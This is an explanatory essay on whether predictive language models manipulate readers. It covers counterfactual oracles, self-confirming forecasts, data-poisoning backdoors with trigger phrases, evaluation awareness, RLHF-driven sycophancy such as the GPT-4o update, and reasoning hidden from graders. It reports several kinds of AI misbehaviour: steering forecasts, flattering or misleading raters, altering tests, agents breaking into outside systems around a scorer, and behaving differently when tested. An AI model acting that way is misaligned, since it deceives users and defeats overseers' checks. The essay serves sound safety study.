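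The two systems also differ in how their training data is chosen. Christiano's argument that good behavior in training carries over to use depends on the training questions being drawn at random from those people ask. Developers of a language model choose the corpus before any user types a prompt, so the argument doesn't apply.

Treutlein accepts that, at least in theory, training alone therefore gives no guarantee about the task he has in mind, writing new research on AI alignment. Hubinger and colleagues write more starkly that if all we know about a model is that it was trained on a prediction task, we can't safely do anything with it, because its behavior on unfamiliar inputs could be arbitrary.

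In practice, language models often perform well on new text. Treutlein points out that most are trained on each example only once, so a low pretraining loss reflects success on unseen passages. He expects more problems in the worst case and with prompts unlike the corpus. Long answers may add to the difficulty, because a deployed model generates text without teacher forcing and is soon continuing mostly from its own words.

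Pretraining and training an oracle with erasures differ clearly on questions about the future. An oracle trained with erasures to forecast next year's profit gets its feedback from next year's profit. Hubinger and colleagues note that a language model predicts later tokens from earlier ones, not later events from earlier events. The model has to infer when a document was written, and they find it unclear whether a model trained only on past text can generalize to later dates.

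Armstrong and O'Rourke also assumed an agent that maximizes its reward, then calculated which answer earns the most. Pretraining yields a network with a low loss, but that network need not maximize anything. Hubinger and colleagues list possibilities for what it might be, which include an agent that minimizes its loss and an agent that maximizes its predictive accuracy in the long run. Armstrong and O'Rourke's reasoning fits an agent that cares only about the loss on its current prediction. An agent concerned with long-run accuracy might sacrifice accuracy on that prediction to make later text easier to predict. Training would discourage the sacrifice, but such an agent could wait until it had an opportunity to influence its later data.

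The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Janus' Simulators*, finds the difference reassuring. He recalls the worry in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that an oracle might be an agent whose goal is to answer questions. Such an agent could seize the world's computers to answer them better, or reduce the universe to uniform goo so that "a uniform goo" would always be the right answer. GPT, Alexander writes, "just genuinely isn't an agent". If he is right, a base model has no goal that would lead it to manipulate anyone, and it doesn't need the protection of a counterfactual design. But this reassurance depends on what kind of system training produces, and the absence of a channel doesn't determine that.

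A counterfactual oracle built from a neural network has the same weakness. Even the small network in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment was much closer to a language model than to the ideal agent in their proof.

Pretraining also lacks a signal, like the erasure symbol in Armstrong's sequence predictor, that the language model's output is unread. Nobody reads the predictions during pretraining, but the input doesn't indicate this, and a user's prompt doesn't indicate that people have started reading.

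A user could try to supply the signal in words. In the comments on his post, Byrnes suggests asking how a person would most likely find a cure for Alzheimer's if the world contained no artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. The erasure symbol has a fixed meaning because it appears in training exactly when nobody sees the answer. But a sentence about a world without AGI, or one promising that nobody will read the reply, is ordinary text. The model's response depends on what usually follows such sentences in the corpus, and many of them come from fiction.

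Even a reliable signal would have a drawback. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that anyone who asks a counterfactual question already knows that they will read the answer, so the question's premise is false from the start. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a different world from the reader's. The objection matters little for a question about the past, whose answer no reader can change, but it matters a great deal for a forecast of a bank run. Without a signal, a language model asked for that forecast could predict either what would happen if nobody read it or what will happen once depositors do. Both interpretations give the same predictions on the pretraining corpus, because the model's output never affected that text, so pretraining cannot favor either one on the basis of loss.

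## Will a model trained this way ignore the effects of its answers once people read them?

Pretraining doesn't determine whether a model will ignore the effects of its answers. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the training data neither reward nor penalize a model for taking its own influence into account. The model's behavior in deployment therefore depends on how it generalizes to cases unlike its training examples.

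Models with the same loss on the corpus could give very different answers to the same question. In the newspaper example, suppose the probability of a run on the bank would be 20% if the newspaper printed nothing.

| How the model chooses its forecast | Forecast | Probability of a run once depositors read it |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts what would happen if nobody read the forecast | 20% | 16% |
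| It starts from 20% and adjusts until the forecast stays true after publication | 10% | 10% |
| It starts from 70% and adjusts in the same way | 90% | 90% |
| It picks the forecast with the best expected score | 97% | 94% |

Only the model that prints 20% ignores the effect of its forecast on readers. The forecasts of 10% and 90% are both accurate after publication, but the 10% forecast calms the depositors, while the 90% forecast probably ruins the bank.

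A model could learn from its training corpus to account for readers' reactions. Hubinger and colleagues note that the corpus probably includes forecasts by earlier models, as well as people reasoning about how others will react to forecasts. A model that can follow this reasoning might also apply it to its own output. It might do so only roughly, by guessing what forecasters will say and then working through a few rounds of reactions. Hubinger and colleagues don't think this is necessarily dangerous, but they worry that nobody knows what guess the model would start from. In the bank example, the bank has a calm month if the model starts at 20% but a run if it starts at 70%.

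### A forecast of stock prices

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model trained on historical stock prices and news articles. Its users ask for the price of a stock one year from now and trade on the answer. If the model has learned that they do this, its prediction can take into account the forecast's own effect on the price. It could then forecast a decline that happens because the forecast leads people to sell.

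The shareholders would all prefer the price to rise, but each is still better off selling after hearing that it will fall. A forecast of a fall can therefore confirm itself even though nobody wants that result. Hudson and Treutlein found a small real-world parallel in online prediction markets on whether a particular person will find a research or romantic partner. A high price makes the person look desirable and a low one makes people suspect a hidden flaw, so either could affect whether anybody gets in touch.

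A model that chose its forecasts by expected accuracy would favor futures that are easy to predict and hard to disturb. Such futures may be terrible, since live humans are harder to predict than dead ones, as Hubinger and colleagues point out. People would presumably refuse to act on a forecast that led to an obviously terrible outcome, so the model would have to find predictable futures that look good to its readers. Hubinger and colleagues find this worrying too, because people are poor judges of complicated, distant futures. Hudson and Treutlein are somewhat less worried because, they argue, a future only has to look good enough for people to go along with it, and the model gains nothing by making it look better than that.

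None of this depends on models generally maximizing their accuracy. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence. It might run an internal search that compares predictions by their expected scores. Developers might train many versions of a model and keep the ones that score best, or customers might do the selecting by buying the most accurate product. Developers might also replace gradient descent with a different training method. A model trained only on historical data might also generalize to exploiting its influence once it has learned that it can affect the outcome.

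### What a model would have to ignore

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its own prediction when choosing it, and consequence-aware if it takes them into account. A consequence-blind oracle treats the rest of the world as constant, so from its perspective only one forecast is correct and it has no reason to manipulate anyone.

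Asking a model about a world without readers does not guarantee that it will ignore how its answer affects actual readers. Hudson and Treutlein compare it to asking a person whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still choose an answer that impresses their friends. Similarly, an oracle could describe a world in which nobody reads its answer, but choose the description for its effect on actual readers.

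An oracle can also be consequence-blind while predicting the actual world. It might have a complete model of the computer it runs on without treating that computer's output as its own current prediction. This oracle could still get stuck in a loop, because it would have to predict a copy of itself, which predicts another copy, and so on. Hudson and Treutlein suggest ending the loop by replacing the copy with a much simpler oracle or a fixed guess about its output, though they leave open which guess to use.

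They define the property more precisely using decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between options. In causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice would cause, while in other theories it also considers what the choice is evidence of. For example, if two copies of a program receive the same question, each copy's answer is evidence about the other's, although neither causes the other. This kind of influence is called acausal.

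According to Hudson and Treutlein, a consequence-blind oracle follows a "lonely" causal decision theory. The theory is causal, so the oracle ignores what its answer reveals about its copies, and lonely, so it also treats the behavior of other people and machines as fixed. A prediction can change the world only through someone or something that reacts to it, so this oracle has no influence left to exploit.

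The oracle must also ignore how an answer affects the questions it will receive later. Researchers call a system myopic if it optimizes each prediction in isolation. An oracle that maximized its total accuracy over all predictions would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimized its total error would benefit from receiving no questions at all. An oracle that optimized how accurate its forecasts look in hindsight would have a reason to make an old forecast come true if it got the chance. All of these oracles could perform equally well on historical data, where their answers can't affect later questions or outcomes.

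Hudson and Treutlein conclude that an oracle that ignores both the causal and acausal effects of its predictions is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no way to make it more likely. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether realistic training would favor such an oracle, because a prediction can affect its own outcome in so many ways.

This pessimism concerns a very demanding property, and the post gives more reason for hope about myopia alone. One commenter asked why discussions of oracles so often treat non-myopia as the default, when an oracle trained on separate predictions would obviously be myopic. The reply was that myopia is more likely than not, but that no gradient pushes the model towards it and nobody can yet guarantee it or test for it.

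### Copies and other predictors

Even if a model ignores how its answers affect the people who read them, its output can still influence people through other predictors. For example, another AI might forecast what the model would write, and people might act on that forecast even if nobody reads the model's answer.

For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a prompt could reliably replace an erasure. The prompt they consider describes people who have committed to ignoring the model's output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, and then states that the generator has produced that number. But the model receives only text, and it might infer that somebody had tampered with the generator. It would also still have to account for other AIs that predict its output. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer prompts that describe a world with no powerful AI systems.

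They also suggest asking only about the past, which no prediction can change. This works only if the model represents itself as existing after the events it is asked about. Even then, the fact that somebody eventually built it is information about how events turned out. The model might treat its own existence as fixed and predict histories that lead to its being built, whatever the prompt said.

Correlation between copies of a model creates a stranger problem. *Training goals for large language models* returns to the text that hacks a training process, now supposing that it becomes the only training example. Treutlein imagines a model whose only goal is a low loss on the current token, and whose earlier copies wrote some of its training data. If this model predicts the hacking text, that is evidence that its earlier copies did too, so the text probably is what comes next and the prediction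 has a low loss. A model that took acausal influence into account might therefore choose the text, even though its goal doesn't include later predictions.

Treutlein expects current language models to behave in the causal way instead, settling on some prediction consistent with what their copies do. He also proposes a remedy: arranging models in ordered groups. The first group trains only on human text, and each later group only on the outputs of earlier groups. Any chain of models predicting models then ends at the first group, which has no earlier copies to coordinate with.

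### Reasons for optimism

Pretraining does not select for models that use their predictions to influence the world. Treutlein and Hudson argue in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that a model trained on historical data may learn how the world works and how to report what it believes, without learning to improve the outcome through its predictions. They compare this to a stop-gradient, an instruction that makes a training program treat some quantity as a constant. Here the constant is the state of the world, so the model makes its forecast match the world only by changing the forecast.

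Reporting honestly may also be easier to learn than maximizing the score. Hudson and Treutlein give the example of a question with two self-confirming forecasts, one putting 80% on outcome A and the other 30%. Under the logarithmic score, the 80% forecast averages −0.50 and the 30% forecast averages −0.61. An oracle that maximizes its score would choose 80%, whereas an oracle that just reports its estimates could report either. Both have to estimate the probabilities, but the score maximizer needs a further calculation to decide what to report. In training, that calculation is unnecessary because it always gives the honest estimate.

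This is a good argument against deliberate steering, though it rests on what seems simpler rather than on measurements of trained networks. It gives less reason to expect a model to ignore its readers altogether. If an honest model correctly anticipates how people will react, its forecast and beliefs adjust to each other until they agree, which Treutlein and Hudson prove can happen only at a self-confirming forecast.

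Which one the model reaches can depend by chance on where it starts. Raising the bank forecast by one percentage point raises the true probability by about 0.4 points near 10% and about 0.6 points near 90%, so small errors shrink with each adjustment. Near 60%, the same change raises the true probability by about 1.2 points, so errors grow. A model that starts slightly below 60% ends up at 10%, and one that starts slightly above ends up at 90%.

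Treutlein and Hudson still consider this oracle safer than one that maximizes its score, because it reports what it believes and doesn't choose the future it prefers. The difference matters even when only one forecast is self-confirming. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which an inaccurate forecast earns a better expected score than the only self-confirming one.

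### Can models tell training from use?

A model that behaves differently in training and in use needs some way to tell them apart. Most experiments have studied evaluation awareness, the related ability to distinguish a test from an ordinary conversation.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this distinction in the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) of six models. They took 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and calculated the average difference in activations. They then used this difference to sort real chat messages from questions in an honesty benchmark. At each model's best layer, the method ranked a randomly chosen message and question in the right order more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

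Two of the models belonged to the Olmo family, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. The base models' activations already separated the two kinds of prompt, and instruction tuning made the separation clearer. But another language model, acting as judge, found at least a weak sign of evaluation awareness in fewer than 1% of the base models' responses, and in 6.1% of those from the final version of the larger model. The activations barely predicted which responses would contain such a sign. However, when the researchers pushed the activations of several models towards the evaluation side, those models more often mentioned being tested.

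*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models had internal representations of the difference between evaluation and deployment, though nobody had explicitly trained them to distinguish the two. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that frontier models, when asked, sorted transcripts of evaluations and deployments better than chance, though the best of them did worse than a simple human baseline. It also describes research in which models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning mentioned an evaluation, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. Recognizing a test can therefore affect a model's behavior, at least after post-training.

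Benchmark questions and chat messages differ in subject and style, so a model can often tell them apart from the prompt. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) investigates a cue that does not depend on the text. Dropout is a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero, and developers switch it off in deployment. A model that could detect this difference would have a sign that it was in training, whatever the prompt contained. LawZero's *Research* page calls this a possible "training awareness" signal.

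The researchers showed eight models two sentences, disturbed the activations for one of them with either dropout or random noise, and asked which sentence they had disturbed. With a strong enough disturbance, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most were always right. An Olmo base model did better than chance, and each later version exceeded 95%. But when they showed the base model a single sentence and asked whether they had disturbed it, it did no better than chance. Only two models, both from the Qwen family, became steadily better at naming the type of disturbance as it grew stronger.

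This evidence is at most suggestive about pretraining. Many recent language models train without dropout, and the eight models had apparently never encountered either disturbance in training. Fornasiere and colleagues want to know whether a model that did train with dropout would recognize it more easily. They add that Anthropic has reported recent models that "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions", but those models had received much more training than pretraining alone.

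All of these experiments measure recognition. To find out whether a model accounts for the effects of its answers on readers, researchers would have to ask it to forecast outcomes that publishing the forecast could change, vary who will read its forecasts, and check whether they shift towards self-confirming or easily predictable outcomes.

### Answers that are sets

Developers could also accept that a predictor will account for how readers react to its answers, but stop it from choosing between self-confirming forecasts. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research proposes this in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*. He sees nothing wrong with an answer that influences people, since they consult an oracle to decide what to do. But he worries that a capable system could use that choice of forecast to bring about outcomes it favors.

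In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that probability correct, although 80% is unstable. Heitzig's oracle instead reports a set of probabilities, which it finds by a fixed rule. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted any part of the set and acted on it. Several sets may meet this condition, so the oracle reports the smallest, which the Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees exists.

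The oracle starts the set with the probability of success if it declines to answer, which is 40% in the example. Announcing 40% would lower the founder's chances to about 31%, so the oracle adds 31%. It then adds the probabilities that would result from announcing 31% and from announcing both numbers together, and continues in the same way. The final set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus some scattered points up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because a process that starts at 40% never gets past the unstable forecast of 80%. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed version that starts with all the self-confirming forecasts, and its answer runs from 10% to 90%.

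The oracle's answer is simpler if it may report only intervals, reactions rise steadily with the forecast, and reactions to a range are no more extreme than reactions to the numbers in it. The interval then runs from the probability without a forecast to the self-confirming forecast that repeated adjustment would reach. For the bank, this would be 10% to 20%. If publication has no effect, the interval shrinks to a single probability.

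Heitzig's rule removes the oracle's discretion, but people still have to choose which version of the rule to use, and Heitzig leaves open which is better. The choice matters because a founder who hears "10% to 40%" may act very differently from one who hears "10% to 90%". The rule also needs an estimate of what would follow each possible announcement, but only the estimate for the announcement the oracle makes can be checked against an outcome. A consequence-aware predictor could distort the other estimates, which would distort the rule's answer.

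Sometimes the set is correct but useless. Boeken and colleagues describe a case in which policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%. The outbreak happens exactly when there is no distancing, so no single forecast can come true. Heitzig's rule would give the set containing 0% and 100%.

Asking for two forecasts, one assuming distancing and the other assuming none, is more helpful here. Each has a single correct answer because the question fixes how policymakers react. But Hudson warns that a predictor can then influence which option people choose. Suppose one plan has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. If the predictor reports both chances accurately, people choose the better plan, and its expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it instead reports a 20% chance for the better plan, people choose the other one, and its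 expected score rises to −0.56. The false forecast goes undetected because the better plan is never tried.

Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. A more predictable outcome then helps them all equally, so no predictor gains by steering people towards it. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to steer, even when the environment encouraged it. When Hudson tried the method on a model that had already learned to steer, it removed the behavior faster and more thoroughly than training that only removed the incentive.

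## How do reused outputs and human ratings reopen the channel?

During pretraining, a model's predictions can't affect the text used to score them, but this holds only for that model and only until the run ends. People publish what finished models write, and developers collect some of it for the next training corpus. Post-training scores a model's responses by how people or other programs react to them, so a response can score higher without being more accurate.

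### AI-written text in the corpus

A corpus collected before 2022 contains almost no text by language models. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of the pages in the last snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

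These figures come from detectors, programs that classify text as human or AI-written and that make mistakes in both directions. A detector's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of AI-written pages that it flags. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of human-written pages that it flags by mistake. If θ is the true share of AI-written pages, the detector flags a share

*q* = θ*s* + (1 − θ)*f*, which gives θ = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

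The main detector in the study was an open model from the company Pangram. It flagged about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English texts in benchmarks it had not trained on, and 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. Nearly all of the flags on those older pages must have been mistakes. If a detector with these rates flagged 25% of a set of English pages, the true share of AI-generated pages would be (0.25 − 0.045)/(0.725 − 0.045), or about 30%.

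Visokay and colleagues extend this correction by letting the error rates vary with the type of page, adding another detector for English text, and carrying the uncertainty about the error rates into the final estimate. The error rates vary widely. The Pangram model wrongly flagged 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language, and it caught only 36.3% of non-English AI-written texts in a test on output from 2023 models, so the non-English estimates are the least reliable.

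A newer commercial detector flagged only two of the 20,100 old pages it checked, which supports treating the open model's flags on those pages as errors. However, the study's two detectors often miss the same AI-written texts. The statistical model assumes that they don't, and this assumption is more likely to make the overall figure of 24% too low than too high.

AI-written text is unevenly distributed. Visokay and colleagues found it on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages with no English. The share was 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .edu and .gov domains. Nearly four-fifths of the growth since 2021 came from sites that few important sites link to, such as those of small businesses and local clubs.

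Using the same archive and the same open Pangram model, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reached a much lower estimate in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. They found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages from July 2026. They didn't correct for AI-written pages the model missed, but even if it missed 27.5% of them here too, the correction would raise the estimate only to about 13%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of pages, since Visokay and colleagues excluded those with little text, and from the score at which each team counted a page as AI-written. The Pew Research Center, which published the lower estimate, reports that its threshold flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT.

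The share is higher among new pages.

| Study | What it counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, old and new | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, old and new | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |

Only 10% to 15% of the pages in the Pew sample carried a publication date, and these may not be typical, but Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found the same share by another method in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They sampled pages from the Internet Archive by the month the Archive first saved them, took the longest English paragraph from each, and ran it through a commercial Pangram detector. By mid-2025 the detector classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Graphite's *AI Now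 Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* gives a share of about 50% for new English articles, which has barely changed since early 2025. Graphite is a marketing agency and counted only articles and listicles, the formats that companies publish to attract search traffic.

None of these numbers is the share of AI text in a particular company's corpus. Developers could also filter out AI text with a detector, but it would miss a good deal. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 328 of every 1,000 English-only pages contain AI text. A detector with the error rates above would miss 90 of them and keep 642 of the 672 human-written pages, so about 12% of the remaining pages would still contain AI text.

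### Retraining on the results

During a pretraining run, the model's outputs do not affect its training data, however much AI text the corpus contains. But an earlier model may have written some of that text, and people may have acted on it, so the output of one run can shape the data for the next.

The company whose baseline profit is 6 shows what this can lead to. Suppose developers train a forecasting model on profits from years when nobody published a forecast, then retrain it each year on the latest result. Investors react to each published forecast, and the resulting profit becomes the next forecast. After *n* retrainings the forecast is

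10.5 − 4.5 × 0.6<sup>*n*</sup>,

which approaches the self-confirming forecast of 10.5.

No training run in this series rewards a model for raising profits. Each run scores the model against finished records using a proper scoring rule, so the model minimizes its loss by reproducing those records. Examining any single run would reveal no channel. The influence builds up across runs because developers keep using the effects of one model as training targets for another.

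Keeping the old records slows this down but doesn't stop it. The right-hand column below shows what happens if the developers add each new result to a growing collection and the model predicts the average.

| Retrainings | Forecast if new results replace old ones | Forecast if old results stay in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 7.80 | 6.90 |
| 2 | 8.88 | 7.38 |
| 3 | 9.53 | 7.69 |
| 10 | 10.47 | 8.59 |
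| 100 | 10.50 | 9.71 |

A model given the date of each record might do worse than this, because it could detect that profits are rising and forecast a further rise.

Ordinary training leaves out the steering term, so retraining ends at a self-confirming forecast rather than the one with the best expected score. That forecast can still be harmful. If the newspaper's first bank-run model was trained on a year of panics and started at 70%, retraining would raise its forecast to 90%.

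Most AI-written pages contain no forecasts, and a dog-walking service's description of itself is unlikely to start such a loop. The company example also assumes that the record of each result enters the next corpus in full, whereas a language model's corpus mixes that record with everything else. The loop requires many people to read what models write about a subject and then write about the consequences, as they might with share prices or a person's reputation. Traits can also pass from one model to the next through AI-written text that nobody acts on.

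If developers start each run with a freshly initialized network, a model's published text affects only the scores of its successors. In continued pretraining, they instead update an existing model on newer text, which the model's own output may have changed. A channel therefore exists in the strict sense, although each update still only improves the model's predictions of that text. If developers also kept whichever series of models had the lowest loss over the years, they would add another kind of pressure, since that series might have achieved its low loss by making the world more predictable.

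### Text planted by outsiders

A corpus can also contain documents that somebody wrote to change the model. Security researchers call this data poisoning. In one form, the attacker plants a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase.

Earlier work assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which becomes impractical as corpora grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of normal text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

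A successful attack would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable each token is, on average, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it raised perplexity by more than 200 on every size of model, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

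Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training corpus of the 13-billion-parameter models. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, like that of Llama 3.1 405B, they would make up about 0.000003%. No one knows whether the same number of documents would be enough at that scale.

A smaller experiment suggests that backdoors can fade. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained public model, taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and then continued training on clean text alone. The backdoor weakened at a rate that depended on how they had introduced it. They also fine-tuned a finished assistant to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than the percentage.

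Poisoning by an outsider isn't a channel, because the planted text doesn't come from the model. Such text would become part of one if a deployed model wrote it and the model's developers trained on it. The result suggests that a few hundred pages could matter in a corpus of billions, so a small overall share of AI text on the web is less reassuring about that risk. But writing gibberish after an unusual phrase is very simple to learn. Passing on a goal, or a habit of deceiving readers, might require far more text, and Souly and colleagues didn't attempt it.

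### Scores that depend on a reader

Preference alignment reopens the channel within a single training run, because anything in a response that affects the rater's choice can affect the score. Accuracy can raise the score, but confidence, flattery and length may raise it too.

Developers can't ask a person about every response, so they usually train a reward model, a network that predicts which response people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high rewards from it. If π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*) is the model's probability of writing response *y* and *r*(*y*) is the reward, the gradient of the expected reward is

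E[*r*(*y*) ∇log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*)].

This has the same form as the steering term that is zero when the corpus is fixed. Training now makes high-scoring text more common, and the score includes the reader's reaction.

A small bias in the raters can become a large one in the model. Suppose a question has only two responses, a cautious one that is correct and a confident one that is wrong. The model writes the wrong one 20% of the time, and raters prefer it in 60% of comparisons. Under the usual formula for turning preferences into rewards, the wrong response's reward is higher by the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

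Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, equal to β times the KL divergence between the new model and the original. Under the model that scores best on this objective, the probability of each response is its original probability multiplied by *e*<sup>*r*(*y*)/β</sup>, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With β = 0.1, the odds of the wrong response increase by a factor of *e*<sup>4.05</sup>, or about 58, and the model writes it 94% of the time. With β = 1, the model would write it 27% of the time.

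If raters choose the wrong response 60% of the time, a pretrained model that only predicted their choice would assign that response a probability of 60%. Training with log loss reproduces a bias at its actual rate, while maximizing reward pushes the model towards whichever response the biased judge favors.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, then gave people a few minutes to judge whether answers were correct. Training made the answers on a reading comprehension task and a programming task more convincing, but not more often right. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task, although the developers had not asked for misleading answers. People with more time might have caught more of the errors, but commercial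 raters also work under time pressure.

Other training signals leave different openings.

| What scores the output | How the output could score better without being better |
|---|---|
| The next token in a fixed corpus | It has no way to do so |
| A person comparing two responses | By pleasing or misleading that person |
| A reward model | By exploiting features that the network overvalues |
| A program that knows the correct answer to a problem | By reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning, or by tampering with the program |
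| Tests run on code that the model writes | By passing the tests without solving the task, or by changing the tests |

Instruction tuning is similar to pretraining in this respect because it uses the same loss on finished examples. However, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that people or existing models write the example responses. If those models learned to please raters, a new model can learn the same habit from their responses before anyone rates its own output.

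### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI wrote that account after an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases in which the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

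When OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, ordinary users became evaluators. A response that told someone what they wanted to hear could earn a thumbs-up, which then became part of the reward for later versions of the model. This could happen without anyone planning it and without the model understanding how OpenAI used the ratings.

User reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It completed the release on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions on April 27, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

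OpenAI's explanation fits the mechanism well, but it is one company's account of its own mistake and contains no measurements. The company didn't report what would have happened without the thumbs data, and it calls the data's effect only likely. The case shows more clearly that favorable user reactions can lead a company to release a model that its own guidelines advise against.

### Choosing models by how users respond

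The release decision would have created a channel even if OpenAI had never trained on the thumbs data. Developers choose among checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) and training data mixtures, and they decide which products to keep. When they base these choices on how people respond to the output, they favor models that produce the desired response, regardless of what the loss in each run measured. Customers do the same, as Hudson noted, when they switch to the product they like best.

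Suppose a company trains eight models and nobody reads their outputs during training. The models differ by chance in usefulness and in how much they flatter people. The two qualities are unrelated and vary equally. User ratings add them together, so choosing a model by its rating can't separate them. If the company releases the model with the highest rating, that model will on average be one standard deviation more useful and one standard deviation more flattering than a typical candidate.

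Choosing once among eight models exerts much weaker pressure than reinforcement learning, because it can only pick from differences that already exist, while reinforcement learning adjusts billions of parameters many times. An elaborate strategy for manipulating readers is unlikely to appear by chance in one of the candidates. Selection is a greater concern when it is repeated, with each generation starting from the previous winner, or when post-training has already taught the candidates to influence people.

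This channel is also harder to remove. A company can leave ratings out of its reward, but it is unlikely to release a product without finding out whether people like it. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good. These measures make flattery less effective, but the evaluators, including expert testers, still judge the model by its output, so a model that could mislead them would have an advantage.

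### Partial blinding in current systems

As of 2026, developers train the strongest deployed systems with reinforcement learning after pretraining and let them use tools, such as web browsers and programs that run code. These systems are no longer blinded predictors. They aren't oracles either, because they can affect the world without persuading anyone. An agent that can edit files might raise its score by changing the test that measures its work. In August 2026, the AI evaluation organization METR reported that agents had broken into outside systems during an evaluation, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

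Developers can still hide some of a system's output from whatever scores it. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it keeps this reasoning from the automated graders it uses in training. If a grader saw the reasoning, training would reward reasoning that raised the score, and a model might learn to cheat without writing down its plan. When the grader sees only the answer, making the reasoning look better doesn't raise the score.

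People may read the reasoning to look for signs of misconduct, but their reading is not supposed to affect the reward. This arrangement resembles the counterfactual oracle, whose readers see only answers that earn no reward.

Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader only partly shields it from the grader's influence, because the reasoning leads to the answer being graded. Suppose a model solves a problem once by honest work and once by a trick that deceives the grader, and the trick scores higher. Reinforcement learning then makes everything the model wrote in the second attempt more likely, including the reasoning that describes the trick. The model can therefore still learn to deceive the grader, though hiding the reasoning removes one reason to conceal the deception there. The same parameters also produce both the reasoning and the answers, so a model that learns to write reassuring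 answers could start to write reassuring reasoning too.

People can reopen this channel without changing the grader. If staff read the reasoning, find a plan to cheat, and discard that version of the model, they select for versions whose reasoning contains no visible plan. Some of those versions will be more honest, and others may only be harder to read. Staff could avoid this selection by never acting on what they read, but then they would have little reason to read it.

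## Why might an accurate predictor write what a manipulative AI would write?

An accurate predictor could produce manipulative text even if developers closed every channel described so far. The predictor may have no goal of influencing anyone, but it writes what it predicts some author would write, and that author may want to influence readers. For example, if the most likely author of a document is a liar, the best prediction of the document contains lies.

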